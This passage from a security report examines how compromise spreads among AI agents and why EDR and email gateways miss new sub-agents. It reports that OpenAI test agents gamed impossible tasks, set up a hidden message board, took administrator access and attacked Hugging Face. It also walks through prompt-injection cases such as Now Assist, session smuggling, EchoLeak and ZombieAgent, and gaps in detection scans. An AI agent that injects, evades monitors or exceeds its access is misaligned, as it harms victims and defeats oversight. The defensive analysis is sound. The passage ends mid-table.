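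Cai and colleagues propose asking the shared parent to approve requests to stop a sibling. This could protect the Bitcoin sub-agent if its parent were uncompromised. But if the attack began in the parent, the parent might approve the request.

The second fix is a memory filter. The framework would label each part of the parent's memory by sensitivity and give a child only the parts its role allows it to see. The sub-agent that tells jokes would then never receive the rule about "popcorn". Cai and colleagues leave accurate labelling to future work.

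Even accurate labels might not stop an injection, because they describe how sensitive the text is, not whether its source is trustworthy. A supplier's invoice is an ordinary document that P needs to enter the payment. The filter could keep salary records from P and still give it the invoice with the hidden instruction.

The third fix, a revision log, deals with copies that remain in child agents after the parent has been cleaned up. When someone removes planted text from the parent, the parent records the removal in a log that its children can read. Before acting on a copied passage, a child checks the log to see whether the parent has withdrawn it. Cai and colleagues suggest that the framework should enforce this check where possible, since a model might skip it or misread the result.

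The log can help only after someone has found the planted text, and only if the parent records the withdrawal, which a compromised parent may not do. A child may also have already turned the instruction into a note in its own words. Withdrawing the original passage would leave that note in place unless the framework had recorded the note's source.

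## What has been shown on commercial products and in real incidents?

The evidence described so far comes from experiments where researchers chose the agents, the settings and the planted text. Researchers have also used a commercial product's default settings against its users, and since September 2025 there have been real incidents involving many agents. These cases differ in who controlled the agents and whether one agent compromised another, so a serious incident may not show that a compromise spreads.

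### A helper with the wrong tools

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT requests, and its Now Assist agents can read and update records in that software. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described how a user with few permissions could get these agents to reveal a confidential record.

Aaron Costello, then a researcher at AppOmni, created a ServiceNow user who could create support tickets but couldn't read other people's. He put an instruction in the description of that user's ticket. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent was meant to read and summarise tickets, but the instruction required changing a record, so ServiceNow's software found a second agent that could do it. The contents of a ticket the user couldn't read ended up in the user's own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.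 In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email data out.

In the main test, the second agent added tools but no authority, although TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes the attack as low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones. By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who started the interaction, so both agents were already acting for the administrator. The user who wrote the ticket gained authority by getting an agent to misuse the administrator's privileges. This is a confused deputy problem in which the first agent can recruit a second when it lacks the tools for the task.

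The attack depended on several settings. The model had to support "agent discovery", which lets agents find each other, and both agents had to be on the same team and marked as discoverable. AppOmni says these are all defaults for agents that a company publishes to the same chat channel. The agents' tools also had to run without a person approving each action. AppOmni doesn't make clear whether that is a default too, which affects how many customers were exposed.

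ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation. Costello likewise told The Hacker News (2025) that this "isn't a bug in the AI". Customers therefore have to change the settings themselves rather than wait for a patch. They can, for example, require approval for powerful tools or put agents in separate teams.

AppOmni has a commercial interest in the problem, since it launched a product to block such attacks on ServiceNow the same month (AppOmni, 2025). But ServiceNow's reply supports the central claim that ServiceNow's product lets agents recruit each other in this way. AppOmni gives no success rate and names no customer that suffered such an attack.

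### A hostile agent at the other end

In the ServiceNow test, both agents belonged to the same company. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied what happens when an agent asks a malicious outside agent for help. It built two demonstrations on the A2A protocol, with a financial assistant that served the user and a malicious research assistant.

The user asked for news about the AI market, and the financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant. Before returning the news, the research assistant sent extra messages. In the first demonstration, these looked like clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its standing instructions, its list of tools and the user's conversation. In the second, the financial assistant bought ten shares the user had not asked for. Unit 42 calls the technique "agent session smuggling".

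The attack works only if the victim's agent connects to the attacker's and the two hold a conversation that both remember. The purchase also required a trading tool that ran without the user's confirmation, and an attacker who already knew the tool existed. Unit 42 considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents.

The researchers found no vulnerability in A2A itself. The main weakness was that the financial assistant trusted the other agent too much, and a fix to A2A alone would not change that. Any protocol that supports a continuing conversation could carry the same messages. Unit 42 argues that a hostile agent is more dangerous than a planted document because it can adapt to the victim's answers. That is plausible, but the demonstrations didn't compare the two.

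The financial assistant's activity log recorded the extra messages and the purchase. An ordinary user would probably have seen neither, because chat products usually show only the final answer. Unit 42, whose parent company sells protection for AI systems, said it had not observed the attack in real use.

### Attackers with their own sub-agents

In September 2025, attackers used their own orchestrator and sub-agents against real organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacks, describes the link to China only as "likely". The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of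 successful intrusions.

The attackers chose the targets and used Claude Code to run the operation. An orchestrator divided the work into tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses, checking stolen credentials and extracting data, and gave them to Claude sub-agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the sub-agents couldn't see the larger purpose. The attackers had also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. The sub-agents were in a similar position to Agent P in the invoice example.

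Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers didn't need to supervise every sub-agent, but they still approved the most important steps, which were the move from scanning to attacking, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

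The attackers also had to check their agents' reports, because Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. Unreliable reports from sub-agents can therefore slow an attacker as well as mislead a defender.

GTG-1002's sub-agents worked for the attackers who ran them, so they were not compromised in the sense used here. Anthropic doesn't describe them taking over any victim's agent. The case is better evidence that an attacker can hide an operation's purpose by splitting it into smaller tasks. Anthropic says the individual tasks looked harmless, but that it eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained. Anthropic is the only source for most of this, though. It could see only how its own model was used, and its report doesn't name the victims.

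### The Cline release that installed OpenClaw

In February 2026, a tampered release of the coding agent Cline installed another agent, OpenClaw, on developers' computers. The Hacker News (2026) reported this at the time, and *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, confirms it. The cause appears to have been a stolen credential rather than one agent spreading to another.

Cline had been using an agent based on Claude to sort incoming reports on GitHub, the site where it keeps its code. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands, so an instruction in a report's title could have led the agent to run an attacker's code. That code could have reached Cline's publishing credentials, because the sorting system shared temporary storage with the release system.

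The security researcher Adnan Khan told Cline about the weakness on 1 January. Cline did nothing until he made it public on 9 February. It then shut down the sorting agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but staff deleted the wrong access token for npm, the registry through which Cline distributes its command-line program. They checked a management page, which showed no active tokens, but the exposed token still worked.

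On 17 February, someone used that token to publish the tampered release. Cline replaced it about eight hours later. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected people may be lower, because one person or automated system can download a package several times.

Rizwan says that OpenClaw is a legitimate program, that the rest of the release was unchanged and that nobody accessed user data. Cline has an interest in playing down the damage, but its comparison of the two releases is specific enough for others to check. Still, the attacker put OpenClaw, which can run commands, on computers whose owners had not asked for it, and could have used the same token to distribute something worse.

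It is less certain how the attacker got the token. According to the account LWN quotes, the attacker planted an instruction in a report's title. Rizwan explains how such an attack could work but doesn't document the theft. Even if that account is right, no agent had to persuade another. The sorting agent gave up a credential, which a person or program then used to publish the release. Cancelling the credential would have stopped the attack, as it would with a stolen token for the accounting system in the invoice example.

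### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents influenced each other on a large scale during a real attack, but no outsider had compromised them. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software vulnerability. Some safeguards were off so that the test would measure the models' full abilities. The agents ran in separate sandboxes but shared Artifactory, a service for installing software packages.

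According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate used Artifactory as a message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

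Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but believed that an automated scorer would check their method. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's explanation puts more emphasis on the agents searching for solutions to the tasks. OpenAI wasn't actually checking the method, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

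OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared related to the tests. Hugging Face's own timeline, published on 27 July, counts 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

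### Who noticed, and when

The main attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI had seen related behaviour weeks earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI, except for the date Hugging Face shut the agents out, which comes from METR.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training began leaving each other messages in Artifactory. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
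| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning of its internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. |
| 4–7 July | Agent activity made Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access, took the service offline, made changes and resumed testing. |
| 8–10 July | Agents created a new message board, reached the internet and found exposed Hugging Face credentials. |
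| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face. |
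| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly. |

OpenAI thus made the connection nine days after the attack began and a week after Hugging Face had ended it. Its monitoring tools had raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July. The first responders identified the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp its significance in early July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

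The alert of 19 July was about a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, not the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating it, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its evidence. Neither company could easily have worked out everything that happened from its own records alone.

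### Did the compromise spread between agents?

Messages clearly affected what the agents did. When one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%. An agent that METR calls PHASEONE[big] sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and other agents passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that METR could trace to PHASEONE[big]. OpenAI lists messages between models as one cause of the incident, alongside impossible tasks and the models' persistence.

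But the agents already had a reason to cheat before they met. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents therefore arrived with the same problem and were looking for a way around it. The 90% figure also covers only agents on the board, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Comparing similar agents with and without access to the board would give a better estimate of how much the messages mattered.

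Schneier asks how the incident differs from the Morris worm, a program that escaped its author's control in 1988 and copied itself across the internet. One difference is that the number of agents grew when OpenAI launched more of them and they found the board, not through infected agents copying themselves. The incident therefore provides little evidence about what a sub-agent inherits from its parent.

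The definition of a compromised agent fits some of the agents in this incident better than others. An agent that accepted another agent's assignment to attack Hugging Face fits, because it was following an instruction that OpenAI had not authorised. The agent that set up the board fits less well, because it was trying to complete its own task and nobody had told it to set up a board. METR says that agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions, and one researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings. An outsider who could post on such a board might be able to exploit agents' willingness to act on requests, but the incident doesn't show whether this would work.

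Access spread more simply, when agents posted working credentials on the board and others used them. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a signing key and related code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. The later agents didn't need to be persuaded of anything or to share a model with the earlier ones. This is a real case of the clean-up problem described earlier, in which an agent's files outlast the agent.

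OpenAI says the models lacked the safeguards it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, Codex's standard instructions and surrounding software reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. If that result holds, ordinary Codex users face a much lower risk of this behaviour. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and the experiments measured the agents' own misconduct, not their resistance to text planted by an attacker.

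METR's findings have limits too. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from the report. The transcripts were so long that the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyse them, but found its judgement unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but it can't rule out subtler cases. A security team that relies on an agent's own record of its actions could have the same problem.

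### Are demonstrations still the main evidence?

The threat is arguably still mostly limited to demonstrations. Unit 42 had not seen its attack in real use, and AppOmni names no victim. A case would match the danger in the invoice example only if it harmed a real organisation, an outside attacker started it, and one agent compromised another that the attacker did not already control.

| Case | Real organisation harmed? | Outside attacker? | Did one agent turn another? |
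|---|---|---|---|
| Now Assist | No, a test | Simulated | Yes |
| Session smuggling | No, a test | Simulated | Yes |
| GTG-1002 | Yes | Yes | No, the attackers ran all the agents |
| Cline | Yes, though the known harm was small | Yes | No evidence of it |
| Hugging Face | Yes | No | Yes, though shared goals explain part of it |

None of the five cases meets all three conditions. The argument is therefore right about an outsider's instruction that passes from agent to agent inside a victim's systems, and the evidence here for that kind of spread comes from demonstrations.

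The argument does not apply to every part of the threat. GTG-1002 had already used sub-agents to break into real organisations, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents took up a harmful project that other agents had started. An attacker who wanted to combine the two would not have to invent either. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident "a major warning shot".

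The lack of a complete case is less reassuring because companies can't reliably recognise one. A company that finds a changed bank account may well record it as fraud or a stolen password and never trace the change back through its agents. As an illustration, suppose that ten such attacks had occurred and that each had an independent 10% chance of being identified and reported. The probability that none became public would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

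## Why may endpoint and email alerts miss a new sub-agent?

A company that fails to trace an attack through its agents probably still has endpoint detection and response (EDR) software and an email gateway. But an agent can create a sub-agent without starting a new program, and an email can hijack an agent without containing anything the gateway checks for.

### How EDR turns events into alerts

EDR software records events on each computer. Process events show which program started, what started it and under which user account. File events show which programs created or changed files, and network events show which programs connected to which addresses. Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that keeps similar records, logs new processes and network connections. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) notes that Sysmon can also log which program looked up which domain name.

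The software records events, but it raises an alert only when something matches a rule or statistical model. A typical rule raises an alert when a document editor starts a command line. People often use both programs separately, but a document that opens a command line may contain malware.

Alerts can therefore miss a new sub-agent either because it produces no event or because its events look normal. Whether it produces an event depends partly on where it runs.

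### Inside the parent, beside it or in the cloud

Some sub-agents run inside the parent's process. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes "teammates", agents that work for a lead agent and can message each other. By default, they all run inside the lead's process. The feature is experimental and off unless a user or administrator enables it. Once it is on, Claude Code can start teammates without the user requesting or confirming them.

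The documentation is less clear about ordinary sub-agents. Anthropic says that Claude Code's sub-agents work within a single session, and OpenAI calls Codex's sub-agents "agent threads", but neither company says outright that they share the parent's process. *Chapter 12* of an unofficial guide by sugarforever describes what appears to be Codex's code and says that each child agent runs as a separate task in the same process.

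When a sub-agent runs this way, the operating system has no new process to record, but there may still be new files. Each Claude Code teammate has a mailbox file on the computer, and Pearce's *Inside the subagent trace file* shows that an ordinary Claude Code sub-agent gets its own transcript file. A security team could write a rule that looks for these files. But programs create data files constantly, so a general rule for new data files would be useless, and Pearce warns that the file layout keeps changing between versions.

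Other agents run in a new process on the same computer. Claude Code users can give each teammate its own terminal pane. The teammate then runs as a separate session, and EDR should record a new process. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's background sessions also have their own processes, which a separate supervisor process runs. Users normally start these sessions themselves, so the sessions aren't strictly sub-agents. But the process event for a background session would probably list the supervisor as the parent, not the session that the work came from, so the event may not show who asked for the work.

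Third, the sub-agent may run in a provider's cloud. According to Anthropic, an agent on its developer platform can create others while it runs, and all of them share the same sandbox, files and credentials. Creating them doesn't involve the user's computer. GitHub's cloud coding agent also works away from the user's computer. Canale and Soulis excluded cloud agents from their study because such agents leave no trace on a laptop.

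| Where the new agent runs | Documented example | What the user's computer can record |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the parent's process | Claude Code teammates, by default | No new process, but possibly a new mailbox or transcript file |
| In a new local process | Claude Code teammates in separate panes | A new process |
| In a provider's cloud | Agents on Anthropic's developer platform | Nothing when the agent is created |

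Anthropic says that Claude can send messages to a user's other sessions on the same computer, on another computer or in the cloud. One chain can involve all three, and EDR on one computer would record only the part that happened there.

### What EDR would record in the invoice attack

Suppose R, the agent that reads the accounts mailbox, runs on the clerk's computer and creates D, W and P inside its own process. Suppose also that the EDR software records files and connections but can't read encrypted traffic.

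| What EDR records | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| R's program connects to the mail server | R read the invoice and its hidden instruction |
| R's program connects to the model provider | R's model decided to follow the instruction |
| No new process, perhaps a few new files | R created D, W and P |
| R's program connects to the shared drive | D collected the supplier contracts |
| R's program uploads data to an unfamiliar address | W sent the contracts to the attacker |
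| R's program connects to the accounting system | P changed the supplier's bank account |

All the activity in the left column belongs to one program under one user account. The upload is the only unusual event, and a rule that flags large transfers to new addresses might catch it. But W's job is to make web requests, so it may contact new addresses every day.

The change of bank account is harder to detect. P connects to the accounting system whenever it enters an invoice, and the fraud uses the same kind of connection. EDR would need information about what P sent and why to tell the two apart. If the agents ran in a provider's cloud, most of the left column would be empty.

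### The behavioural twin

Canale and Soulis studied whether a company can find the agents that employees run without approval, including home-made ones that aren't on any list of products. This is a simpler problem than finding a compromised agent. An obvious approach is to look for programs that, like agents, keep a connection to an online service and run commands.

To explain why this isn't enough, they divide what a detector can observe about a program p into two parts:

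x(p) = (β(p), ι(p)).

For a program p, β(p) is its behaviour, such as which processes it starts and when it connects to the internet. ι(p) is its identity, such as its name, its publisher and the name of the service it connects to. Two programs a and b are "behavioural twins" if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b).

A detector that uses only behaviour cannot distinguish an agent from an ordinary script that does the same things with a service unrelated to AI. It therefore either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the script.

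Canale and Soulis call this result trivial. It matters in practice only if real programs are nearly twins, and they argue that many are. When a developer installs a package with npm, a common JavaScript tool, npm downloads files over an encrypted connection and may run commands. Code editors and administrators' scripts do similar things.

The argument doesn't rule out every detector based on behaviour. Language models send their answers in small pieces, and an agent often runs a command just after an answer ends. Canale and Soulis accept that a detector could use this timing to separate agents from ordinary scripts, but leave testing this to later work.

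Their own program, Agent Detector, checks identity first by looking for a process that connects to a known AI service. It then checks whether that process also runs commands. It also looks at installed software, settings and, with enough access, records of programs that ran earlier. It shows the user a notice about the company's policy, but doesn't read conversations or block anything.

### Twelve agents and nine harmless programs

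Canale and Soulis tested the idea on one Windows laptop with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads. Most of the agents kept a connection to a real AI service and repeatedly sent a harmless command to an open command line. They used invalid keys, so no model answered them. The three AI components were a program that loaded software for running models, an MCP server with no agent attached, and a script that contacted a model but had no tools.

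Three of the harmless workloads ran the same scripts as agents in the test but connected to a package index, a package registry or Microsoft's business software. Five others were ordinary developer tasks, such as installing a package or building a program. The last was a script that had inherited an AI-related setting but didn't use AI.

The researchers compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods. One looked only for the names of known AI programs. The "interpreter rule" flagged any program that runs scripts, such as Python, if it had an encrypted web connection and had started a command line. The "any-program rule" applied the same two conditions to all programs. They ran the test five times with ordinary user rights and counted a program as flagged if a method flagged it in most runs.

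| Method | Agents found, of 12 | AI components flagged, of 3 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Any-program rule | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the npm installation. They missed an agent that used a model on the same computer, because it had no outside connection. They also missed an agent that controlled a browser instead of a command line. The any-program rule also flagged the code editor and the Windows desktop program on the researchers' laptop.

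False alarms matter more when harmless programs are common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are agents and the interpreter rule performs as it did in the test. It would flag 75 agents and 400 harmless programs, so only about 16% of its alerts would be for agents. The real share of false alarms is probably lower, because the researchers chose difficult twins. If the rule flagged only 5% of harmless programs, about 63% of its alerts would be for agents. Even then, most of those agents would probably be doing what their users wanted.

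Agent Detector's perfect score also overstates its accuracy. An earlier version missed four of the agents and raised a false alarm about the script with the inherited setting. The researchers fixed both faults and then tested the new version on the same programs. When they repeated the test with administrator rights, Agent Detector found 11 of the 12 agents.

The sample was also small. Precision, the share of flagged programs that were agents, was 69% for the interpreter rule and 100% for Agent Detector, leaving out the AI components. But the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 39% to 91% and 74% to 100%. Canale and Soulis say the test shows where each method fails but is too small to rank them. The failure on twins is convincing despite the small sample because it follows from the rules' design.

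### Agents that a scan misses

Agent Detector normally scans a computer once an hour, but in the main test it scanned each program within seconds of the program starting, when an agent is easiest to find. Canale and Soulis ran further tests under less favourable conditions.

An agent that ran for five seconds finished before the scan and went completely undetected. If such an agent starts at a random time, an hourly scan has about a 1 in 720 chance of happening while it runs. Sub-agents that do one small job could finish almost as quickly.

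The researchers also tested an agent that contacted its model every ten seconds and closed the connection after five seconds. They scanned it 40 times at random intervals and found it 15 times (37.5%). If that rate held for hourly scans and each scan were independent, an agent that worked for four hours would have about an 85% chance of appearing in at least one (1 − 0.625⁴). Repeated scans are therefore much more likely to find a long-lived agent than a brief one.

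Even a permanent connection can become hard to identify. Many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so Agent Detector relies on the computer's temporary record of recently looked-up names to tell them apart. In a six-minute test of 12 agents using these services, every agent stayed connected, but Agent Detector couldn't identify any of their connections after 295 seconds. An hourly scan would therefore usually miss an agent that kept one connection open. The problem is smaller for providers such as Anthropic that publish addresses reserved for their AI service.

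Continuous records would help detect agents that run only briefly. Canale and Soulis suggest a rule that raises an alert when a program looks up the name of an AI service and then starts a command line. They didn't test this rule, and it would not cover agents whose activity the computer can't record. In their tests, for example, every method missed an agent inside WSL 2, a Linux system that runs in a virtual machine on Windows.

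### From agents to sub-agents

The study looked for agents, not sub-agents, so we can only infer how it applies to a new sub-agent. A sub-agent may well be harder to find, because Agent Detector groups its evidence into one finding per tool and user. If the clerk is already running Claude Code, ten new sub-agents in the same process would probably just add evidence to the existing finding. A security team would learn only that the clerk uses Claude Code, which it may already know.

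A sub-agent with its own process is easier to connect to its parent. In an early test run, Agent Detector linked an MCP server to the AI coding agent that was running the experiment for the researchers. The link was correct, because the coding agent had started the process that led to the server. To keep such links from distorting the results, the researchers began starting each test program through another program that exited immediately, so the test program had no running ancestor to be linked to. A product that starts sub-agents through a short-lived intermediate program could unintentionally break the link in the same way.

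The twin argument is stronger for compromised agents. Canale and Soulis can separate an agent from an ordinary script because the two connect to different services. But P uses the same software, model provider and accounting system whether it enters a real invoice or a fraudulent bank account. If its behaviour and identity are the same in both cases, written x(honest P) = x(compromised P) in the researchers' notation, a detector that uses only those features must give the same answer for both.

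Real attacks will often match an agent's normal work less closely. W's upload to the attacker changes both the amount of data sent and the name of the service that receives it, so a detector could in principle flag it. The argument applies best when a compromised agent misuses a tool in a way that resembles its normal work.

### Why the email passes the gateway

EDR starts too late to stop the invoice email from reaching R. The email gateway can act earlier, but its usual checks look for threats to a person or a computer. It can compare links with lists of dangerous sites, open attachments in a test environment and check whether the sender's address is forged. An email that says "change this supplier's bank account" in hidden text can pass these checks if it has no link or attachment and comes from a real account.

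An attack that steals data usually has to include a destination address, which the gateway can check. But a new address may not be on any list of dangerous sites, and the link that carries the data may not exist when the email arrives. A flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in February 2024 let an email make the assistant search the user's inbox and put the results into a link, which sent the data to the attacker if the user clicked it. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July, according to *Trust No AI* (2024).

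In the EchoLeak attack, the user didn't have to click anything. The security company Aim Security found that an outsider could send a Copilot user an email that made the assistant retrieve other company data and put it in a web request the attacker could observe. *EchoLeak* (2025) calls this the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the service and said it knew of no attacks on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

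The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, in which hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent find private data in a Gmail inbox and send it to an attacker. The request that sent the data came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser or in the records of their company's computers. OpenAI has fixed this flaw too, and the analysis doesn't treat it as evidence of attacks on real victims.

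Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later attack on ChatGPT that could steal data from connected services such as Gmail and GitHub. Radware, a security company, also demonstrated how the attack could reach more victims. According to SecurityWeek, the attack began with malicious emails or files and could change ChatGPT's long-term memory so that the theft continued in later conversations. Radware reported the flaw in September 2025 and OpenAI patched it in mid-December, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*.

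Radware claims in a description of a talk about ZombieAgent that endpoint protection, network monitoring and data-loss prevention tools "cannot detect these attacks". This is plausible for theft that happens entirely on OpenAI's servers, because the stolen data doesn't pass through the targeted company's computers or network. But Radware sells security products, and its claim is too broad, because the malicious email still has to reach an inbox and a connected service may keep its own record of what ChatGPT read.

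EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent show that an email can start an attack whose later steps take place mostly outside the user's computer. Each hijacked an assistant that was already running, and none involved an attacker creating sub-agents. But if a hijacked assistant could create sub-agents in the cloud, the company's EDR would have no more to record than it did in these cases.

### Mail from a real account

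A hijacked agent that can send email poses another problem because its messages are not forged. Mail systems use three common standards to check senders. With SPF, the receiving server checks whether the sending server is on a list that the domain's owner publishes. With DKIM, it checks a digital signature from a domain. DMARC requires at least one of these checks to pass for the domain in the visible "From" address, and lets the domain's owner ask receiving servers to reject messages that fail.

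If R sends a message from the accounts mailbox, it goes through the company's own mail server. That server is on the SPF list and adds a valid DKIM signature, so the message passes the checks. This result is correct because the message did come from the company, but the checks can't show whether the clerk wanted to send it. They have the same limit when a criminal uses a stolen password to send messages from someone's mailbox, but an agent can also send them during normal working hours from the computer it always uses.

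Messages between colleagues may get even less scrutiny because some companies place the gateway only where mail enters or leaves the organisation. If R emails another employee whose agent reads their inbox, the planted text may not pass through the gateway again.

In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this kind of spread with Morris II, a worm that targeted AI email assistants in a test environment. An email contained text that made an assistant copy that text into its reply. The next assistant stored the reply and could later repeat the text to someone else. The worm could also steal personal data or send spam. The tested models, including Gemini Pro and GPT-4, are now old, so Morris II is mainly useful as an early example of an email attack that needs neither malware nor a forged sender.

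A gateway could also search messages for text that looks like instructions to an AI system. That might stop crude attacks, such as long passages in invisible type. But an email asking for a change of bank details can be genuine, and attackers can reword their instructions. The filter has to solve much the same problem as the agent's model, possibly with less information about what the user asked the agent to do.

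### Effects that still raise alerts

EDR can be useful without recognising a sub-agent. An attacker usually wants more than control of an agent, and the next steps may produce events that existing rules cover. A hijacked agent may start a command line, read stored passwords, install a program or connect to a computer it has never contacted. Monitoring caught one such effect two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI received the alert about agents scanning its internal network.

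EDR may also notice when one program reads another's memory. Canale and Soulis warn that Agent Detector could set off such an alert, because it reads running programs' settings from memory. An agent that searched other programs' memory for access keys might also set one off. But the agent wouldn't need to search if its framework had already given it the keys, as OpenClaw does when a sub-agent uses the main agent's credentials.

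These alerts are therefore most useful when a hijacked agent has to do something outside its normal job. An agent that writes code may run commands all day, so another command is little evidence of a compromise, but the same command from P, which only needs to enter invoices, would be a good reason to investigate. A company can make unusual events easier to recognise with its existing EDR by giving each agent a narrow job and running it under a separate account.

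Vendors are also adding detection designed for agents. Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint now identifies AI agents on company computers when it observes their processes, according to Canale and Soulis. Microsoft's list of detected agents includes OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Desktop. This will help companies find unapproved products, but Defender can miss a home-made agent that isn't on the list. Microsoft also defines an agent as a combination of a user, a device and a type of agent, so one Claude Code session with no sub-agents and another with twenty could count as the same agent.

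There is little independent evidence about such products. Canale and Soulis compared Defender and other commercial tools only by their documented design, and measured only their own detector. They know of no earlier academic study that compared behavioural detection with a combination of signals on the same set of agents. Their programs and test are public, so others could repeat the work with commercial products.

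A test of sub-agent detection would need a different design. Researchers could have one product complete the same task with and without a planted instruction, running its sub-agents in the parent's process, in new processes and in the cloud. They could then count how often each security tool raised an alert in the compromised runs and in the normal ones. A tool that alerted whenever an agent created a sub-agent would find every compromised sub-agent, but it would also interrupt every ordinary task that used sub-agents.

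## Why is communication between agents hard to monitor?

A tool that read agents' messages could reveal more about the invoice fraud than EDR can, because it could compare R's request to P with what the clerk had asked for. But it would need access to both messages and a way to tell that R's request was harmful. To investigate afterwards, the company would have to work out who was behind each action and connect records from different systems.

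### Where the messages travel

Messages between agents in the same process never cross a network. In *Detecting Threats in Multi-Agent Orchestration Systems*, Ben Naim (2026) notes that AutoGen messages are objects inside a process, so tools that monitor the operating system can't detect them. Agent frameworks often keep their own records. CrewAI, for example, logs which agent handed a task to which. But Ben Naim says these logs usually go to developers' debugging tools and not to security teams. He works for ARMO, which sells security monitoring, but companies can easily check his claim by looking at where their own logs go.

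Agents can communicate through shared files or memory. A file log may show R writing a note and P reading it a week later, but nothing marks the two events as a message. Agents may also use a channel that nobody meant for communication, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board before the Hugging Face attack.

Messages between agents in different organisations normally travel over encrypted links, so a network sensor can't read them. Each organisation can still record the messages at its own end, but not what the other organisation's agent does with them.

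### What A2A shows each side

The A2A protocol assumes that agents can't see each other's internal workings. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, an agent that wants help reads the other agent's "card", which describes its abilities, address and login method. It then gets a task ID and updates on the task's state, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. One goal of Google's early A2A specification is to let agents from different suppliers work together without exposing their internal workings.

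Suppose P belongs to an outside accounting firm and R sends it work through A2A.

| Information | Can R's company see it? | Can the accounting firm see it? |
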